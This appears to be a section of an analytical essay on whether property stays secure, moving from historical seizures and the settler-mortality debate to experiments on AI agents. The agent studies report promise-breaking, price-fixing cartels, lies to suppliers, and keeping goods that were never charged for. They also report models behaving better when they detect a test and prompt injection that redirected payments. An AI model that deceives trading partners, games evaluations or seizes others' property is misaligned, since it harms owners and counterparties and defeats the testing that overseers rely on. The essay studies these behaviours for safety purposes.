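Even voters can lose savings they do not expect to need soon. In 2010 Hungary told about 3 million members of private pension funds that they would lose part of their future state pension unless they moved their savings to the state. About 97% did, and the government gained assets worth roughly a tenth of national income. Most members were years from retirement, and people already drawing pensions lost nothing.

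### Where the owners did better

| Owners | Gap in power | Shared legal system | Did the taker lose by it? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very large | In name only | No, though the war was costly | About 30 years |
| Russian owners | Large once the old state fell | Yes, until the revolution | Yes, heavily | Months for most large firms |
| Cherokees | Very large | Partly, through treaties and federal courts | Settlers gained, the treasury paid | 10 years |
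| Indian princes after 1947 | Large | Yes | No | 24 years |
| British landowners | Grew slowly | Yes | No | Over 50 years |
| Japanese landlords | Very large under occupation | Yes | No | About 4 years |
| Taiwanese landlords | Large | Yes, under a new government | No | About 4 years |

A shared legal system usually affected how owners lost their property more than whether they lost it. Under such systems, British landowners received the market price and Taiwanese landlords received part of it, but Japanese landlords received very little. Slow change gave owners time to adapt, though the princes' experience suggests that the stronger side can also forget over time why it made a promise.

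Only the Russian seizure clearly ruined the taker's economy, and it hit millions of peasants and managers whose effort the state still needed. The fear of economic collapse therefore protects workers more than it protects people who live on rents. Seven cases are too few to show how often owners lose. Historians also write more about dramatic seizures than about centuries in which nobody took anything, so the table probably makes property look less secure than it has been.

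### Statistical evidence that institutions last

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared 64 former European colonies to test whether institutions persist. They argued that Europeans settled where they expected to survive and built institutions there that protected property, but set up states to extract wealth where disease killed most newcomers. If these institutions lasted, the death rates of early settlers should predict how safe property is today.

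Rich countries may have secure property because they can afford good courts, so simply comparing rich and poor countries cannot separate cause from effect. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used settler mortality as an instrument, a variable that affects income only through institutions. They measured the security of property with an index of expropriation risk for 1985–1995, which runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest. Settler mortality explained 27% of the variation in the index, and a tenfold higher death rate went with a score about 1.4 points lower. In their main estimate, each additional point on the index raised the logarithm of income by 0.94 (standard error 0.16), which would make a country about 2.6 times as rich. By this estimate, institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

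Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, disputed the mortality data. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their borders. Seven African countries, including Angola and Uganda, were assigned rates from French campaigns in western Mali. Mali's rate, 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers, came from multiplying the death rate in a two-month yellow fever epidemic by six. The figures for 16 Latin American countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops, scaled up by 4.25. Some rates were for soldiers in barracks and others for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease far more often. The campaign rates tended to come from countries that are now poorer and less secure.

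| Data used by Albouy | Countries | Effect of log mortality on the safety index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 64 | −0.61 | 0.17 |
| Without rates borrowed from other countries | 28 | −0.59 | 0.19 |
| Adjusted for campaigns and forced labourers | 64 | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| Both changes | 28 | −0.35 | 0.22 |

With both changes, the effect of mortality on institutions is no longer statistically significant, and adding controls such as latitude weakens it further. If mortality does not reliably predict institutions, researchers cannot use it to estimate how institutions affect income. Many of the corrected confidence intervals for that estimate are infinite.

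Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60% of the sample and coded campaigns inconsistently. They agreed that some death rates were too high to be representative. When they capped mortality at 250 per 1,000, a maximum suggested by a leading nineteenth-century authority, their results held even in Albouy's 28 countries. Albouy objected that the cap removes much of the variation within Africa and gives more weight to doubtful differences elsewhere. He also argued that settlers in places like Canada brought a whole civilization with them, so property law alone cannot explain their effect on income.

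Albouy is more convincing on the quality of the data, and the estimate of 0.94 is too fragile to rely on. But the dispute matters less for whether institutions last, because Acemoglu and colleagues also compared constraints on rulers in 1900 directly with the safety of property in 1985–1995, which requires no mortality data. The early constraints explained 20% of the later variation. That is evidence of persistence, but the other 80% reflects measurement error and other factors, including changes between the two periods.

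Neighbouring countries tend to resemble one another, which can make even this kind of link look stronger than it is. Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, reanalysed 27 studies of historical persistence, replacing the historical variable with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often fitted modern outcomes better than the real history did. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper of the same name, proposed tests to detect the problem.

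### Peru's forced labour and who kept their land

Comparing villages on either side of a border avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries. From 1573 to 1812 the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their men to the silver and mercury mines, under a system called the mita. Communities just across the boundary sent nobody. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared the two sides along a stretch where the altitude and the ethnic mix were the same. She found no difference between the two sides in local taxes or population before the mita began.

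Almost two centuries after the mita ended, household consumption was about 25% lower in the districts once subject to it, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common. The consumption survey is too small to support very flexible models, but the finding on children's height rests on many more observations. The design is much stronger than a comparison of 64 countries, although nearby villages, like nearby countries, resemble one another.

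Dell attributes part of the gap to land ownership. The colonial state kept large estates out of the mita districts because they would have competed with it for workers, and left the land there communally owned. After independence, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles. Outsiders seized much of their land, and rebellions and cattle theft followed. Outside the mita districts, big landowners had been secure since the seventeenth century. They had the connections to get roads built and shielded the people on their estates from the state's worst demands.

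This is some evidence that small owners can benefit from having powerful ones beside them. But Peru broke up the great estates in the 1970s, and the families that had been secure for three centuries lost them. The roads remained, and so did the difference in living standards. The effects of an institution can outlast both the institution and its owners, so a study that finds persistent effects may be of very little help in predicting what investors' heirs will own.

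Strong institutions can also protect seized property against claims by its original owners. The United States and Australia score near the top of the index that Acemoglu and colleagues used, because their governments seldom seize property now. But much of the property in both countries is land that settlers took from people like the Cherokees and the Aboriginal Tasmanians. In 1992 Australia's High Court recognized for the first time that Aboriginal title had survived colonization, but held that valid grants of full private ownership had extinguished it on the land they covered. If AIs or a small group of people took most property during a few chaotic years, strong institutions afterwards would make the loss harder to reverse.

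### How far human cases bear on AI

History is most useful for judging what governments and other people might do, since in all these cases humans took property from other humans. A future legislature that taxed the owners of AI, or bought them out with compensation that inflation then made worthless, would have close precedents.

The cases are weaker evidence about AIs themselves. Human conquerors usually needed the conquered to farm, pay taxes or keep order. Assadi says the Spanish made Aztec royalty into nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. An AI that could do all this work would have no such reason for restraint. Georgia also needed thousands of settlers to fill the Cherokees' land, whereas AIs could use copies of themselves. Even when human societies differed most in weapons, numbers and organization, their people had similar intelligence and could marry, learn each other's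 trades or change sides.

Other differences favour human owners. The British came to Tasmania as strangers, whereas AIs learn from human writing, including a great deal of law, and start work inside human companies under human contracts. They may therefore treat property more as citizens do than as conquerors do. Researchers can test this on existing systems rather than relying on history.

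## How present AI agents treat property and agreements

Assadi argues that AIs would follow shared property rules because each would risk losing its own holdings if the rules broke down. AI agents can already trade, make promises and cheat, so researchers can observe whether they cheat when they would gain from it.

### Six agents and too little work

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) studies six identical agents in a small world where work is scarce. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy. It loses 3 units a day and 0.08 each time it calls its model, and it drops out permanently when it reaches zero. New energy comes only from three computer-security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. At the average of about 23 calls a day, an agent that never solved a puzzle would run out within eight days. Agents can talk, vote, give energy away and compete for puzzles, but nobody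 tells them to be honest, keep promises or share.

The study covers 24 such worlds, each lasting up to 25 days. Some used OpenAI's GPT models and others used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a separate trial world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they made 86 transfers. Thirty-four of these went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. When Zhang and Shang made energy purely symbolic, so that no agent could run out, the agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matched worlds.

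In 18 of the worlds, the agents elect one of themselves to assign the puzzles, and candidates may promise a puzzle to a supporter. Zhang and Shang count a promise as broken only if the candidate won, assigned all the puzzles and gave none to the supporter, who had met every condition. The agents made 54 promises, kept 15 and broke 2. The other 37 were never clearly tested. One winner later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it," after giving all three puzzles to other agents.

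The agents kept 15 of 17 promises, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%. Ten of the 17 promises also come from the worlds where energy was symbolic. The agents' 20 loans can't show how often they default, because a transfer counts as a loan only if energy comes back within a day.

In six other worlds, agents held the same elections, but the software assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the winner real control over assignments raised inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, and winners assigned more work to themselves. However, it also reduced the number of days without any assignment and shortened the longest period that an agent was shut out of work. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about property is that the software prevents agents from taking each other's energy, so it tests promises and the use of office but not theft.

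### Rival vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in a vending-machine simulation. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Opus sold no water the next day. It accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, then matched Sol's price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). Management never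 intervened in anything.

Sol had a financial incentive to break the agreement. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. Under the agreement, each sells 10 and earns $6.50. By undercutting the others, Sol sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70 on the first day. Whether Sol stays ahead depends on how its rivals respond. If they match its price of $2.14, Sol earns only 10 cents a day less than under the agreement, and the losses would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain. If a price war instead drives the price down to $1.60, Sol earns $5.50 a day less and is worse off overall by the third day of the lower price.

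Sol came first in this round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Price-fixing is a poor test of whether agents respect contracts, because price-fixing agreements are illegal and unenforceable, and breaking one helps customers.

Dealings with suppliers are more informative. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs by each model and four Arena games among the three. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number.

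| Model | Average Arena balance | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | None, after considering it about 30 times | Invented price histories, refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |

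In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The new supplier matched the false price. Two of the three models also kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for, when they should have reported them, which is closer to taking property than lying about a price is.

More dishonest models did not consistently earn higher profits. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in Andon Labs' tests, had the highest solo balance in September, $15,515. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and also earned less. The models differ in general business skill as well as honesty, so these comparisons cannot show how much a given model gains by cheating.

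AI agents' behavior also changes quickly between versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5, released within months, joined none. The rivals differed but the rules and the goal were the same, so much of the change probably comes from how Anthropic trained the models. Any theory that predicts an AI's respect for rules from its incentives alone would have trouble explaining this.

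Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models with the same underlying rate would differ by that much about one time in ten. In one Arena game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilization. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect, whether or not it is the most harmful. If so, owners would need good monitoring more than AIs that know property law.

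Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the simulations with Andon Labs, concluded that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents were trying to raise profits (Harvard (2026)). Nobody had either told the agents to cut corners or forbidden them to. The main weakness of these games as evidence is that the score counts only money and no authority punishes anyone. They show how agents behave in business without a working legal system, whereas the proposals by Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein would give AIs one.

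### Earlier experiments and Microsoft's market

Two experiments from 2024 had agents share resources or form a state. In GovSim, five agents fish the same lake. It holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, so together they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the models tested overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best sustained it in only about half of the runs. In "Artificial Leviathan", agents could farm, trade or rob one another. At first they robbed, but they later submitted to a single ruler and became largely peaceful. This closely follows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account of how states arise, which was certainly in the model's training data. The designers also gave the agents psychological drives, as Zhang and Shang point out. The 2026 agents in Zhang and Shang's own study were given no such drives, and still kept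 one another running and held elections. But those agents had no common stock to deplete and no way to rob one another, so the study does not show that newer models would pass the older tests.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents buy meals and home repairs from businesses' agents. When dishonest businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents by hiding instructions in messages, some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Most agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. The models tested are now old. Because the researchers scripted the dishonest sellers' tactics, the experiment measures how well an agent protects its owner's money, but not whether it would steal, which also matters to anyone who relies on an agent to manage savings.

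### Laws that agents wrote for themselves

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked six models to draft a constitution for a nation of AIs in a virtual world. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played all the characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and an expert on digital rights. The characters proposed articles, debated them and voted, producing 627 clauses across all the sessions.

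All 40 drafts banned the enslavement of AIs, 38 protected agents from arbitrary termination, and 35 required an agent's consent before anyone modified it. Many also guaranteed every agent a minimum of computing power. Of the 49 clauses on self-modification, 41 made it a right and none banned it outright.

The agents treated computing power much as people treat property. Some clauses counted using another agent's processing time without its consent as theft. One called for all agents to contribute 2% of their idle computing to a common pool. Another let an agent spend at most 2% of its daily computing on copying itself without special approval, similar to the limits on copying that Salib and Goldstein want. But outside a virtual world, the computers already belong to somebody. A right to a minimum of computing power would be a claim on that owner's hardware, so even agents that faithfully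 followed their idea of a fair constitution could violate human property rights.

Humans appear in only 33 of the clauses, from 13 of the 40 sessions, and two of the six models wrote 27 of the 33. The instructions described humans as visitors at most, and as absent in half of the sessions, so the low count is not evidence that the models have a preference for excluding people. The count does suggest that rules AIs make for themselves will not cover human owners unless somebody asks for that.

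The drafts were also weak on enforcement. Only 18 of the 86 clauses about termination named who may end an agent, and 27 demanded due process without naming anyone to judge the case. The character who spoke first supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace, and with two models the character meant to defend authoritarian rule voted for everything. A deeper weakness is that writing a rule does not commit an agent to following it. Fable 5, for example, could state the law on price-fixing accurately and still consider breaking it.

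### Imitation and the awareness of being tested

Developers train all of these agents on human writing, which is full of contracts, trials and stories in which thieves are punished. An agent that keeps a promise may have calculated that honesty benefits it, or it may be copying what people do in that writing. The agent acts the same way in either case until the incentives change. A norm learned from that writing could be removed by further training, but it might hold even for an AI with nothing to fear, which would be more reassuring for human owners than Assadi's argument.

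Agents increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

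Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence for the newest models than for older ones. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 43% of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 6.6% instead of 10%. The 43% comes from Claude Mythos 5.2, whose awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice in that share of audit transcripts. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report how behaviour changed. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because the customer was only part of the simulation, and it might have paid a real one.

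### Measuring what happens as one agent grows stronger

No agent in these experiments could dominate the others, but most arguments about AI and property concern what happens when one side can. A more informative test would keep the game fixed and change only one agent's advantage. Suppose six agents run businesses and any of them may try to seize another's stock. An agent m times as strong as its victim succeeds with probability m/(m + 1). The strong agent earns 1 a day from trade with each partner, 20 days remain, and the intended victim owns stock worth 30.

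| Victim | Who stops trading with the attacker | Trade lost | When seizure pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading partner | Only the victim | 20 | If m is above 2 |
| Trading partner | All five other agents | 100 | Never |
| Idle owner who lives on rent | Nobody | 0 | At any m |

An agent that had absorbed the norm against stealing would rob nobody in any of these rows. One that cared only about profit would start robbing trading partners once its advantage passed 2, unless enough bystanders punished it. Researchers should therefore also record how bystanders respond. The share who stop trading with a robber would give a rough estimate of how likely a seizure is to undermine the rules, and Assadi's argument depends on that likelihood. Comparing the first and last rows would show whether agents protect an owner who produces nothing, which is the position most people would be in if they lived on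 dividends. Half of the games could include the possibility that a newcomer stronger than everyone else will join, since Assadi expects the fear of such a newcomer to restrain even the strongest agent.

Such a test would need far more games than the four that the newest models have played in the Arena. Researchers would need about 62 games at each level of advantage to distinguish reliably between robbery in 10% of games and in 30%. A year of Vending-Bench with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so a shorter game would be more practical. They could repeat some games with peralice's extra line to see how much of the good behaviour depends on the agents knowing about the test. At the highest level of advantage, the strong agent should be able to edit the register of who owns what, because an AI that ran a country's banks and courts could take property without a fight.
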